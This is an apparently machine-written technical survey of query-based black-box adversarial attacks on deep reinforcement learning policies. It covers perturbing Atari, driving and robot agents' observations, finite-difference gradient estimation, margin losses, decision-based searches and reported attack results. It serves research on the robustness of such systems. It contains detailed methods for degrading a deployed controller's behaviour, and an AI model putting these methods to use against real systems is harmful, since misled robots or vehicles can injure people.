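# Query-based black-box attacks on the observations of deep reinforcement learning policies

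## Policies, observations and attackers without inside access

In a query-based black-box attack on a reinforcement learning policy, an attacker makes the policy, a trained decision-making system, act badly by slightly altering what it observes. The attacker cannot inspect the system's code or internal numbers, but can give it inputs and read its outputs. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program chooses actions using a neural network, a large function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers have applied deep reinforcement learning to games, robots, driving and energy management.

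### An agent that plays Atari

Many experiments on these attacks use agents that play Atari 2600 video games. The set-up goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). An emulator produces colour frames of 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to grey, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four frames into one observation, which is the network's input. A single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its velocity, which a network can roughly infer from several frames in a row, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The number of input values in one observation, *d*, is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224. The network outputs one number for each action the game allows, and the games they tried allowed between 4 and 18 actions.

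The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function *R*, a transition probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of reaching state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. At each time step the agent takes an action, receives a reward (in Atari, the change in score) and moves to the next state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and *T* is its length in time steps. In the set-up of *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the agent acts on every fourth frame and an episode lasts at most 27,000 time steps, which is half an hour of play.

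A policy, written π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action. Some policies always pick one definite action for a given input, while others give each action a probability π(*a* | *s*) and draw from it. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, with discounting where the experimenter applies it:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

The Q-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues outputs an estimated Q-value for every action, and its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Other training methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), produce networks that output action probabilities directly. The attacker targets the trained policy, called the victim policy, whose weights stay fixed after training.

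The state includes the emulator's internal memory, which the pixels on the screen only partly reveal. Papers on attacks mostly write *s* for both the screen and the state. This shorthand is harmless as long as the reader remembers that the attacker changes only the pixels.

### Changing the observation and nothing else

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the observation attack its standard form. At each step the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the policy's observation of the state *s*, so the policy chooses its action from π(· | *s* + δ). The environment then transitions from the true state *s*. In Pong, for example, the attack can change the image of the ball that the policy receives, but it doesn't move the ball in the game.

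An attack on observations can do harm only by changing the action the policy chooses. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such attacks with attacks on the environment's dynamics. In a ball game, for example, moving the ball changes the rest of the game whatever the policy does, whereas changing only how the ball looks in the observation has no effect on the game if the policy still picks the same action.

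Zhang and colleagues turned this into a theorem. The most that an optimal attacker can take away from the policy's expected return, from any state, is at most

$$\alpha \cdot \max_{s}\ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

Here *B*(*s*) is the set of observations that the attacker may substitute for *s*, and the total variation distance *D*<sub>TV</sub> measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities, from 0 for identical to 1 for disjoint. A policy whose action probabilities hardly change under perturbation cannot lose much return, but the constant α is large. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while the discounted returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The guarantee is therefore informative only if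 the action probabilities shift by about one percentage point or less.

An attacker with no limits could blank the screen, so every study restricts δ. The most common restriction is that no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, written ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε. All 28,224 numbers may then change at once, but each only slightly. The alternative is to limit how many inputs change and let those few change a lot. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) altered a single pixel position out of 84 × 84, about 0.01 per cent of a frame. In Breakout, this cut the return of each of the four policies they tested, all trained by different algorithms, by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced a DQN's score from 10,000 to 0.

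The two limits describe different physical situations. Small changes everywhere suit an attacker who has access to the data stream between the camera and the network and wants the changes to go unnoticed by a human observer. A few large changes are closer to a sticker on a road sign, which anyone can see but few people would think about.

### What an attacker with the weights can do

Someone who has the network's weights can calculate a good perturbation in one step using the gradient, the list of slopes that gives how fast a function's value rises or falls as each input changes. Backpropagation, also used to train neural networks, computes the gradient efficiently. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method for image classifiers. The method computes the gradient, at the input *x*, of a loss *J* that grows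 as the model's answer gets worse. It then shifts every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so δ = ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>*J*). The paper's explanation of why this works so well uses a linear function of *n* inputs whose weights have average size *m*. The small shifts all move the output in the same direction, for a total of ε*mn*. For an Atari agent's 28,224 inputs, scaled from 0 to 1, and ε = 0.001, this is about 28 times the change an average input could produce alone by moving across its whole range. The method's strength comes almost entirely from knowing the signs, since random noise of the same size has contributions that cancel on average and so does far less.

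Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, showed that the method works on policies. They attacked agents for four Atari games, trained with DQN and two other algorithms. Their loss measured the mismatch between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on the policy's top-ranked action. A DQN policy switches abruptly between actions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and Huang and colleagues first had to convert the Q-values into smooth probabilities. In many cases ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. That is smaller than one grey level of an 8-bit image, so the change would be lost if the attacker had to deliver it as an image file, and the result concerns an attacker who can write directly to the network's input.

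Another version of the attack concentrated the same total change, ε*d*, on only the most influential inputs, and it did the most damage. In one Pong example, the attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point.

Later defences have made policies harder to fool, but not immune. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Korkmaz that even the best robustly trained Atari agents remained susceptible to perturbations along certain directions that do not depend on the particular policy.

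### Three ways to attack without the weights

Take the weights away and the gradient goes with them. Attackers have found three ways round this, and they need quite different things.

One way to attack without inside access is to train a substitute model for the same task and use its gradients to compute a perturbation, which often fools the target as well. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) reported such transfer between two DQNs with similar architectures that had learned from the same game experience. Huang and colleagues then measured how transfer weakens as the attacker knows less. Perturbations transferred best between policies trained with the same algorithm and less well between algorithms, though for most games even the latter lowered the return significantly. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and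 colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who faces an unknown PPO model, trains a DQN in the same environment and develops the attack against that DQN. Some attackers who use substitutes also query the target, as in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), where the target's outputs served as labels for training the substitute, but they still compute the perturbation from the substitute's gradient.

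Another attacker never queries the victim and works only from records of behaviour. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered an attacker who can only alter the input frames and eavesdrop on the signals passing between agent and environment, with no access to the game. The attacker uses those signals to train a model on a related task, such as predicting the next frame or imitating the agent's actions, and attacks that model. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, built an attack from recordings of safe driving and the attacker's own practice runs. It sent a small physical robot off its indoor track in 17 of 19 runs without test queries to the robot's policy.

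The remaining type of attacker queries the victim policy directly. A query consists of one input given to the policy and the output the attacker reads from it. The attacker submits a perturbed observation, reads the output, adjusts the perturbation and tries again. The output may contain a number for each action or only the chosen action, and the attacker may use this output to estimate the inaccessible gradient or to guide a random search. The rest of this report covers query-based attacks in this sense.

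Once an attacker has a substitute for the victim policy, they can use it to craft attacks without querying the victim. But training the substitute requires an environment or a large number of the victim's responses, and the attack's success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the victim, which the attacker cannot check in advance. Recorded behaviour may be hard to get, and it covers only situations that happened to arise. Queries test the victim policy itself and require neither a simulator nor a substitute, but the victim must respond often enough and quickly enough.

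### Why an episode is harder to attack than an image

Most query methods began as attacks on image classifiers, where the image stays fixed while the attacker works on it and the attack succeeds once the classifier gives a wrong label. When a policy is playing a game, the observation changes while the attacker is working, and causing one wrong action does not necessarily make the attack a success.

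A classifier's test images are independent of one another, whereas each of a policy's inputs depends on the actions that came before. Once a perturbation changes one action, the game enters states it might never have reached otherwise, and perturbations prepared for the original course of play may no longer work. An attacker who perturbs every step of a 27,000-step Atari episode must also choose 28,224 × 27,000 numbers, roughly 762 million, most of them without knowing what later frames will look like.

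The goal also belongs to the episode as a whole. For a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues showed that the lowest value an attacker can force satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

At every state, the attacker picks the false observation that minimises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of future rewards, assuming the attack continues. Solving this exactly requires knowing the policy's response to every allowed observation and the environment's transition rules, and a query attacker knows neither at the start.

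So attackers often choose a goal they can measure at each step. Qu and colleagues first aimed to minimise the episode's total reward, then aimed instead to change the chosen action. They argued that a departure from the best action leaves the rest of the episode short of the best return. This can work very well if the attacker picks the right moments. Against a DQN playing Breakout, changing a single pixel in an average of six frames, out of about 535 in the episode, cut the return from 224 to 13.7. Most moments matter much less. In Pong, a wrong move does little harm while the ball is far from the paddle, because there is time to correct it.

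But a return short of the best may still be far from the worst. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) show this with a small grid world in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One square ends the episode with a reward of +1 and another with −1, and the best and worst routes both move right through the same gap. An attacker who pushes the agent off its preferred action at every step also pushes it away from the gap, so it never reaches the −1. To do the most harm, the attacker has to leave the agent alone at the gap and mislead it later.

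## What a query reveals about the policy

Queries to the victim policy differ in whether the environment executes the action the policy returns. In a side query, it does not, so the game or robot stays in the same state and the attacker can try another perturbation of the same observation. In a live query, the environment executes the action and moves to the next state, so the attacker can no longer retry the earlier observation.

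Side queries require access that ordinary play does not provide: a copy of the policy, an interface that answers on request, or a delay between the observation and the action. Qu and colleagues expect such delays in medicine, where time may pass between measuring a patient and giving the treatment a policy prescribes. An Atari game at normal speed leaves about 67 milliseconds between decisions, so all the side queries for one step must fit into that time, but an attacker using an emulator can pause it for as long as necessary.

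An attacker can make any number of side queries without changing a policy that is a plain function of its input, but many policies also depend on something other than their input.

### Memory, stacked frames and sampled actions

Some policies are recurrent networks, which keep a memory of past inputs in a list of internal numbers called the hidden state *h*. The network updates *h* with every input, *h*<sub>t</sub> = *f*(*h*<sub>t−1</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>), and computes the action from it. A test input therefore changes the hidden state, even though it doesn't affect the environment, and the difference between two replies no longer reflects the inputs alone. To avoid this, the attacker must restore the hidden state after each test input or run a copy of the policy through the same history. Otherwise, the test inputs also influence the policy's next real action. Memory also gives some protection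 against attacks. Schott and colleagues cite two studies in which recurrent networks were more resilient, because a single false frame counts for less in a sequence.

The four-frame stack of an Atari agent is a milder case. The network keeps no state between queries, so an attacker who can write the whole stack at its input can repeat side queries freely and alter all 28,224 values. An attacker placed earlier, between the screen and the stack, controls only the 7,056 values of the newest frame. The three older frames keep any perturbations they already carried, and the newest frame stays in the stack for the next three decisions. Each test frame sent by this route pushes out a real one, so after four queries the stack contains only test frames.

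A policy may also draw its action at random from π(· | *s*). In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) evaluated one group of Atari agents this way, while their DQN agents always took the top-ranked action. If the reply contains the probabilities, the random draw doesn't affect the attacker. If it contains only the drawn action, the same input can bring different replies, and a new action may be due to the perturbation or to chance. Repeating the query reduces this uncertainty slowly. After 100 side queries on one input, the estimate of a probability near one half still has a standard error of 0.05. Image classifiers whose labels vary at random pose the same difficulty, and *PopSkipJump* (2021) presents an attack on them.

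### From Q-values down to a single action

A query reveals the most when it returns a DQN's full list of Q-values. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an attacker who collects such lists, each paired with the short sequence of observations that produced it. Q-values estimate the return from each action, so a single query on the true observation *s* identifies the action the policy rates worst. The attacker can then try to minimise *Q*(*s*, π(*s* + δ)), the Q-value at *s* of the action the policy chooses at the false observation *s* + δ. The attacker has to use the Q-values at *s* because those at *s* + δ rate the actions for the false observation.

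This loss changes only when the chosen action changes. To get feedback from small steps, the attacker can pick a harmful target action and track its Q-value at *s* + δ minus the highest Q-value among the other actions. Almost any change to the input changes this difference slightly, because a neural network's outputs vary continuously with its inputs.

Action probabilities contain less. Both Qu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues converted a DQN's Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function:

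$$p_a = \frac{e^{Q_a}}{\sum_b e^{Q_b}}$$

Adding 100 to every Q-value leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so they preserve the differences in expected return between actions but not its overall level. A PPO policy's probabilities reveal less about return because they are not estimates of it. An action with probability 0.001 may be disastrous or merely the second-best choice.

An attacker who sees the policy's action probabilities can compute the distance between the action distributions before and after a perturbation, or the margin loss described below. Small perturbations usually change both. But when the top action has a *Q*-value 20 higher than the runner-up's, the runner-up's softmax probability is about two in a billion, and a system that rounds its outputs to six decimals will return the same probabilities after a small perturbation as before.

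Action probabilities also help decide when to attack. Qu and colleagues computed the entropy of the action distribution, scaled so that it equals 1 when all actions are equally likely and approaches 0 when the policy is nearly certain. They attacked only frames whose entropy was below a threshold. In Pong, entropy was low when the ball was close to the paddle and a wrong move could lose the point.

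A robot's action is often a list of continuous numbers, such as the torques at its joints, so even a reply containing only the action gives graded feedback. The attacker can measure how far the action has moved, ‖π(*s* + δ) − π(*s*)‖, or how close it is to a harmful action *â*. Sun and colleagues use the second measure as their loss for continuous-action policies, and apply it to the mean when the policy draws the action from a normal distribution. Small input changes normally produce a detectable change in the reply, unless the action is already at a limit, such as full throttle, or random noise hides the difference. However, there is no natural threshold for success, because nearly every perturbation changes a continuous action slightly, and a slight change may do no harm.

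A query reveals least when the policy returns only a single discrete action, such as "left". From one such reply, the attacker can compute only a binary loss, based on whether the action has changed or whether it equals a chosen target. Small changes to the input almost never change this loss.

### The margin loss

For replies with probabilities, Qu and colleagues proposed a loss whose sign shows whether the action has changed. Let *o* be the action the policy chooses at the true observation, the one with the highest probability there. The margin loss is the highest probability among the other actions, minus the probability of *o*, both measured at the perturbed observation:

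$$M(\delta) = \max_{j \neq o} \pi(j \mid s+\delta) - \pi(o \mid s+\delta)$$

The attacker tries to make *M* as large as possible. If *M* is positive, at least one other action *j* has a higher probability than *o* at *s* + δ, so a policy that always takes the most probable action no longer chooses *o*. If *M* is negative, *o* is still the most probable action, and the policy still chooses it. If *M* is zero, *o* ties with at least one other action, and the choice depends on how the policy breaks ties.

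The proof uses only the order of the numbers, so it also holds for Q-values. It does not cover policies that sample their actions. With two actions, *M* = 0.1 means probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so the policy will still take its original action 45 per cent of the time. To force a particular action *â*, Sun and colleagues reverse the subtraction and use the probability of *â* minus the highest probability among the other actions, which is positive exactly when the policy picks *â*.

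Maximising the distance between action distributions does not guarantee that the policy's action changes. Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 to three actions and chooses the most probable one. One perturbation shifts the probabilities to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, a total variation distance of 0.40, but the policy still chooses the first action. Another shifts them to 0.46, 0.49 and 0.05, a distance of only 0.04, and the policy switches to the second action. An attacker who maximises distance would pick the first perturbation, even though it leaves the action unchanged. The margin, which is the highest probability among the other actions minus the probability of the original action, ranks the two correctly, at −0.85 for the first perturbation and +0.03 for the second.

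Qu and colleagues chose the margin for this reason, and their genetic search stops as soon as it finds a positive value. The survey by Schott and colleagues describes the search's objective as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between distributions, but the original paper uses the margin. Such a distance is more useful for a policy that samples its actions, because a shift in probability changes the policy's behaviour even if the ranking of actions stays the same.

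### Searching along the boundary between two actions

When a query returns only a discrete action, the attacker sees only the sign of the margin. The policy divides the space of observations into regions, one or more for each action. The action changes only at the boundaries between regions, so the slope inside a region is zero. An attacker who compares two nearby observations therefore almost always gets the same action twice and learns nothing about which way to change the observation.

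Decision-based attacks, developed for image classification, get around this. The attacker starts from an input the model already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified.

Boundary Attack, the earliest method of this kind, works by trial and error. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes how Boundary Attack draws a random step that reduces the distance to the original image, keeps the step if the classifier still gives the wrong label, and discards it otherwise. It needs many queries, partly because it makes no use of the discarded steps.

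The HopSkipJump method of Chen and colleagues also learns from the steps that fail. It repeats three operations:

1. It finds the boundary on the line between the current false image and the original. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the switch and repeats. Twenty queries narrow the position to about a millionth of the starting distance.
2. From the boundary point *x*, it tries *B* random directions *u*<sub>b</sub>, each of length 1, with a small step *r*. The reply φ is +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it has reverted. The method then averages the directions, each multiplied by its reply:

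$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \varphi(x + r\,u_b)\,u_b$$

3. It moves along this average direction, away from the original label's region, and halves the length of the move until the label is wrong. Then it returns to the first operation.

The average works because the boundary is nearly flat at small scales. About half of the random directions lead to a wrong label, and multiplying by φ reverses the rest, so every term points partly towards the wrong-label side. The components parallel to the boundary largely cancel, leaving a direction roughly perpendicular to it. The method thus obtains a gradient direction from yes-or-no replies, but only at the boundary, where both replies occur.

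Chen and colleagues tested attacks on ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 input values each, and measured the largest change to any one value on a scale from 0 to 1. The query counts are for a single still image. HopSkipJump's median change was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. Boundary Attack's medians at the same counts were 0.262, 0.234 and 0.030. Forcing a label chosen in advance was much harder, and HopSkipJump still needed changes of 0.091 after 20,000 queries.

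No published work seems to have tested either method on a reinforcement learning policy. Schott and colleagues list both among black-box attacks in general, but the only derivative-free attacks they mention being used on policies are finite differences and the genetic search of Qu and colleagues. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) made no queries and instead trained a substitute network on recorded episodes of a DQN's play to predict the DQN's next action or next ten actions.

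A policy should in one respect be easier to attack this way than a classifier, because any earlier observation at which it chose a different action can serve as the starting point. But the method needs many side queries, and its steps are very small. Chen and colleagues set the step length *r* to the current distance from the original observation divided by the number of inputs. For an Atari observation at a Euclidean distance of 10 from the original, a typical pixel would change by about 0.000002, far less than one grey level, so only an attacker who can write directly to the network's input could take such steps.

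### When a changed action does not lower the return

All of these losses concern a single step, while the attacker's aim is a low return. Qu and colleagues argue that departing from the best action lowers the return. This holds for an optimal policy, but trained policies are seldom optimal, so a perturbation may instead correct a mistake. The argument also does not establish how much the return falls. For a DQN, the easiest actions to change tend to be those whose Q-values are almost equal to another action's, so the change reduces the estimated return very little.

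Experiments by Sun and colleagues show how much the choice of objective matters, even for attackers who can use the victim's gradients. They attacked a DQN playing RoadRunner that other researchers had trained for robustness. It scored about 39,100 without attack. With ε = 3/255, random noise lowered the score to about 23,800. Making the best action less likely lowered it to 9,800, and maximising the distance between action distributions lowered it to 19,000. Steering the policy towards actions with low Q-values did less damage than noise, leaving the score at 39,900. An attacker trained over whole episodes to choose which direction to push the policy lowered the score to 1,400. Scores varied widely between episodes, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

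Low Q-values can mislead an attacker because they measure the expected return when nobody interferes later. Sun and colleagues prove this with small constructed environments, and an example with made-up numbers shows why. At a first decision, the agent can stop and collect 5, or go on to a second decision that pays 10 or 0. Without an attack, the policy gets the 10 with probability 0.9, so going on is worth 9 and stopping looks like the worst action. If the attacker can cut that probability to 0.3, going on is worth only 3. The attacker should therefore encourage the policy to go on at the first decision and attack at the second. An attacker who instead suppresses the action with the highest Q-value, or promotes the one with the lowest, pushes the agent towards the guaranteed 5.

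Choosing when to attack does not fully solve this problem. Qiaoben and colleagues prove that an attacker who can skip steps, but who only pushes the policy off its preferred action without choosing the replacement, can still fail to produce the lowest return. The policy may switch to an action that is only mediocre.

### An example with two states

Sun and colleagues also compared objectives in an environment small enough to solve exactly, with two states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.8. The calculation below uses their rewards and transition probabilities in the order listed, starting with state 1. In state 1, the three actions earn −0.1, −1 and 0.1, and lead to state 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. In state 2, they earn 0.4, 1.5 and 0.1. The victim policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.215, 0.429 and 0.356 in state 1, and 0.271, 0.592 and 0.137 in state 2.

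Averaging over the actions gives two equations for the expected discounted returns *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> from the two states:

$$V_1 = -0.415 + 0.8\,(0.529\,V_1 + 0.471\,V_2)$$

$$V_2 = 1.010 + 0.8\,(0.203\,V_1 + 0.797\,V_2)$$

The solution is *V*<sub>1</sub> = 1.56 and *V*<sub>2</sub> = 3.49. In state 1, the Q-values of actions 1, 2 and 3 are then 1.30, 1.48 and 1.81, so action 3 is the best and action 1 the worst, although the policy takes action 2 most often.

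Each attacker may change the action probabilities in state 1 directly, by a total Euclidean distance of at most 0.2. Sun and colleagues found that three common per-step objectives all miss the most harmful change. The objectives are to make the "best" action less likely, to make the worst action more likely, and to move the distribution as far as possible from the original. The first has two versions, since "best" can mean the most probable action or the one with the highest Q-value. Working through the numbers gives these results:

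| Objective in state 1 | New probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Return from state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.215, 0.429, 0.356 | 1.56 |
| Make the most probable action less likely | 0.297, 0.266, 0.438 | 1.59 |
| Make the action with the highest Q-value less likely | 0.297, 0.511, 0.193 | 1.40 |
| Make the action with the lowest Q-value more likely | 0.378, 0.347, 0.274 | 1.41 |
| Maximise the Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.052, 0.507, 0.441 | 1.69 |
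| Minimise the return itself | 0.351, 0.439, 0.210 | 1.38 |

Two of the attacks help the victim. Making action 2 less likely moves half of the lost probability to action 3, which is better. Maximising the divergence nearly eliminates action 1, the worst action, because it is also the rarest, and taking probability from the rarest action increases the divergence most. Total variation distance is no better at predicting how much an attack harms the victim, since six different changes reach its maximum and the return after them ranges from 1.40 to 1.73.

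The two objectives that use Q-values come close to the minimum, but each is based on one action and spreads the remaining change equally over the other two. The most harmful change moves probability from action 3, nearly all of it to action 1. Finding this change requires the Q-values of all three actions. Those values depend on the environment's rewards and transitions, and a reply that lists only this policy's action probabilities does not include them.

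## Finite differences taken one input at a time

An attacker who receives score feedback can estimate the slope of a loss without the weights, by changing one input slightly and comparing the scores. This estimate is called a finite difference. Repeating it for every input gives an estimate of the whole gradient, which the attacker can use in the fast gradient sign method in place of a gradient from backpropagation. Finite differences are the most basic zeroth-order method, meaning an optimisation method that requires only a function's values, not its derivatives.

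### The formula and its error

Let *L*(*s*) be the loss that the attacker computes from the reply to observation *s*, and let *e*<sub>i</sub> be a list of *d* numbers with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. The central difference raises input *i* by a small step *h*, lowers it by the same step, and divides the change in the loss by the distance between the two inputs:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{L(s + h\,e_i) - L(s - h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

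To find the error, hold the other inputs fixed and treat the loss as a function *f*(*x*) of input *i* alone. Taylor's expansion gives its value a short distance away:

$$f(x \pm h) = f(x) \pm h f'(x) + \frac{h^2}{2} f''(x) \pm \frac{h^3}{6} f'''(x) + \dots$$

Subtracting the lower value from the upper one removes *f*(*x*) and the *f*″ term, which have the same sign in both. Dividing by 2*h* leaves

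$$\frac{f(x+h) - f(x-h)}{2h} = f'(x) + \frac{h^2}{6} f'''(x) + \dots$$

The error is of order *h*², so halving the step cuts it to a quarter. A one-sided difference, which compares *f*(*x* + *h*) with *f*(*x*), keeps the *f*″ term. Its error is about *h f*″/2, so halving the step only halves it.

The expansion assumes a smooth function. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the network's output has kinks. If a kink lies between the two test inputs, the central difference mixes the slopes on either side. A smaller step makes this less likely.

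With central differences, the attacker measures each slope separately using two queries, so *d* inputs need 2*d* queries, as *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) explains. One-sided differences need only *d* + 1, because they all share the policy's output for the unchanged observation. For an Atari observation with 28,224 inputs, the central method takes 56,448 queries, all of which have to be side queries.

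Finite differences also required many queries in earlier attacks on image classifiers. According to *Prior Convictions* (2018), the first attack to use them in this basic form succeeded but needed a prohibitive number of queries. An ImageNet photograph has about 270,000 inputs at the size given in *AutoZOOM* (2018), so estimating one gradient takes more than half a million queries.

### A policy with two inputs

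Suppose a policy observes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and chooses the more probable of two actions, A and B. The log-odds of A, ln(*p*<sub>A</sub>/*p*<sub>B</sub>), equal 3*x* − *y*. At the observation (0.2, 0.1) they are 0.5, so A has a probability of 0.62 and the policy chooses it. The attacker doesn't know the formula, but can work out the log-odds from the probabilities in each reply. With *h* = 0.01, the four queries give:

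| Input (*x*, *y*) | Log-odds of A |
|---|---|
| (0.21, 0.10) | 0.53 |
| (0.19, 0.10) | 0.47 |
| (0.20, 0.11) | 0.49 |
| (0.20, 0.09) | 0.51 |

The slope for *x* is (0.53 − 0.47)/0.02 = 3, and the slope for *y* is (0.49 − 0.51)/0.02 = −1. The attacker should lower *x* and raise *y* to make A less likely. A sign step of 0.15 moves the observation to (0.05, 0.25), where the log-odds are −0.10, so the policy switches to B.

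An attacker who picks the two signs at random succeeds one time in four. Lowering both inputs by 0.15 leaves the log-odds at 0.20, raising both gives 0.80, and raising *x* while lowering *y* gives 1.10, so the policy still chooses A in all three cases. Lowering *x* while raising *y* works for any ε above 0.125, whereas lowering both inputs works only above 0.25.

With more inputs, an attacker rarely needs every sign. If a loss is linear and equally steep in every input, getting three quarters of the signs right achieves half the full effect.

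The log-odds here are linear in the inputs, so the estimates are exact for any step size. The probability of A is a curved function of the same inputs, so its estimates have some error. Its true slope for *x* is 0.7050. A central difference with *h* = 0.1 is off by 0.0043, and one with *h* = 0.01 is off by 0.00004, a hundredth as much. A one-sided difference with *h* = 0.01 is off by 0.0026, about 60 times the error of the central difference with the same step.

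### Choosing the step when replies are rounded or noisy

If smaller steps always gave better estimates, the attacker would make *h* as small as possible. But replies have limited precision. If each computed loss can be off by η, the slope can be off by η/*h*, which grows as the step shrinks. Writing *C* for the size of *f*‴/6, the total error is at most about

$$C h^2 + \frac{\eta}{h}$$

which is smallest at *h* = (η/2*C*)<sup>1/3</sup>. For a loss accurate to six decimal places, η is 0.0000005, and with *C* = 1 the best step is about 0.006. With a step of 0.0001, rounding alone could shift the slope by 0.005. That hardly matters for an input with a slope of 3. It matters a great deal for one pixel among thousands, whose slope may be smaller than the rounding error, so that both queries return the same numbers.

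An attacker who must submit test inputs as 8-bit images also cannot use a step smaller than one grey level, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Random noise in the replies does more damage than rounding. If the noise in each loss has standard deviation σ, the noise in the slope has standard deviation σ/(√2 *h*). With σ = 0.001 and *h* = 0.0001, that is about 7, more than twice the larger slope in the example above. Defenders can exploit this by adding randomness themselves. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) describes a simple random change to a classifier's outputs that did not affect its accuracy but made two gradient-estimation attacks fail, even after the attacker had adapted to it.

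### Tests on driving, Atari and simulated robots

Xiao, Pan and colleagues applied central differences to reinforcement learning policies in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, released in 2019 and published in revised form in 2022. They adapted the method from work by Bhagoji and colleagues on image classifiers. Three of their five victim policies were DQNs, one each for Pong, the Atari driving game Enduro and the racing simulator TORCS. The other two controlled robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the one-legged jumper Hopper. Xiao and colleagues had trained these two with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions.

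The attacker first picks a target action, the one with the lowest Q-value at the true observation. For a DQN, the loss is the cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the softmax probability of the target action. For a robot, it is the squared distance between the policy's action and the target. The attacker estimates the gradient of this loss and shifts each input by ε in the direction that lowers the loss.

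Both losses require more information than the action the policy chooses. Xiao and colleagues write the DQN's policy as the single most probable action, but their loss needs the probabilities or Q-values used to select it. A DDPG policy outputs only an action, while a separate network, the critic, estimates Q-values during training. To find the lowest-valued action, the attacker needs access to the critic or another source of Q-values, which a deployed robot does not need in order to act.

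The bounds on a scale from 0 to 1 were ε = 0.05 and 0.10 for TORCS, and 0.005 and 0.01 for the other tasks. Xiao and colleagues compared the attack with the fast gradient sign method in two forms, one using the victim's weights and one using a substitute policy that the attacker had trained in the same environment with the same algorithm. In TORCS, the returns over the first 500 frames were:

| Attack on the TORCS policy | Reported queries per frame | Return, ε = 0.05 | Return, ε = 0.10 |
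|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 571.4 | 571.4 |
| Fast gradient sign, victim's weights | – | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Fast gradient sign, substitute policy | – | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Finite differences, full estimate | 14,112 | 11.9 | 14.9 |
| Adaptive sampling, 10 iterations | about 1,230 | 220.6 | 22.3 |
| Adaptive sampling, 20 iterations | about 2,030 | 89.8 | 23.6 |
| Adaptive sampling, 40 iterations | about 3,530 | 43.2 | 18.9 |

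The full estimate did nearly as much harm as the true gradient, and more than the substitute. Random noise did no harm. When Xiao and colleagues added it from the tenth frame onwards, the return was about 582. The harm therefore depended on the direction of the perturbation, which could be found with queries alone.

The results for the other victims were less uniform:

| Victim and return without attack | ε | Victim's weights | Substitute policy | Finite differences |
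|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 6.0 | 0.005 and 0.01 | −14.0 | −14.0 | −13.0 |
| Enduro, 43.0 | 0.005 and 0.01 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah, 8,257.1 | 0.005 | 3,447.6 | 2,149.7 | 6,173.8 |
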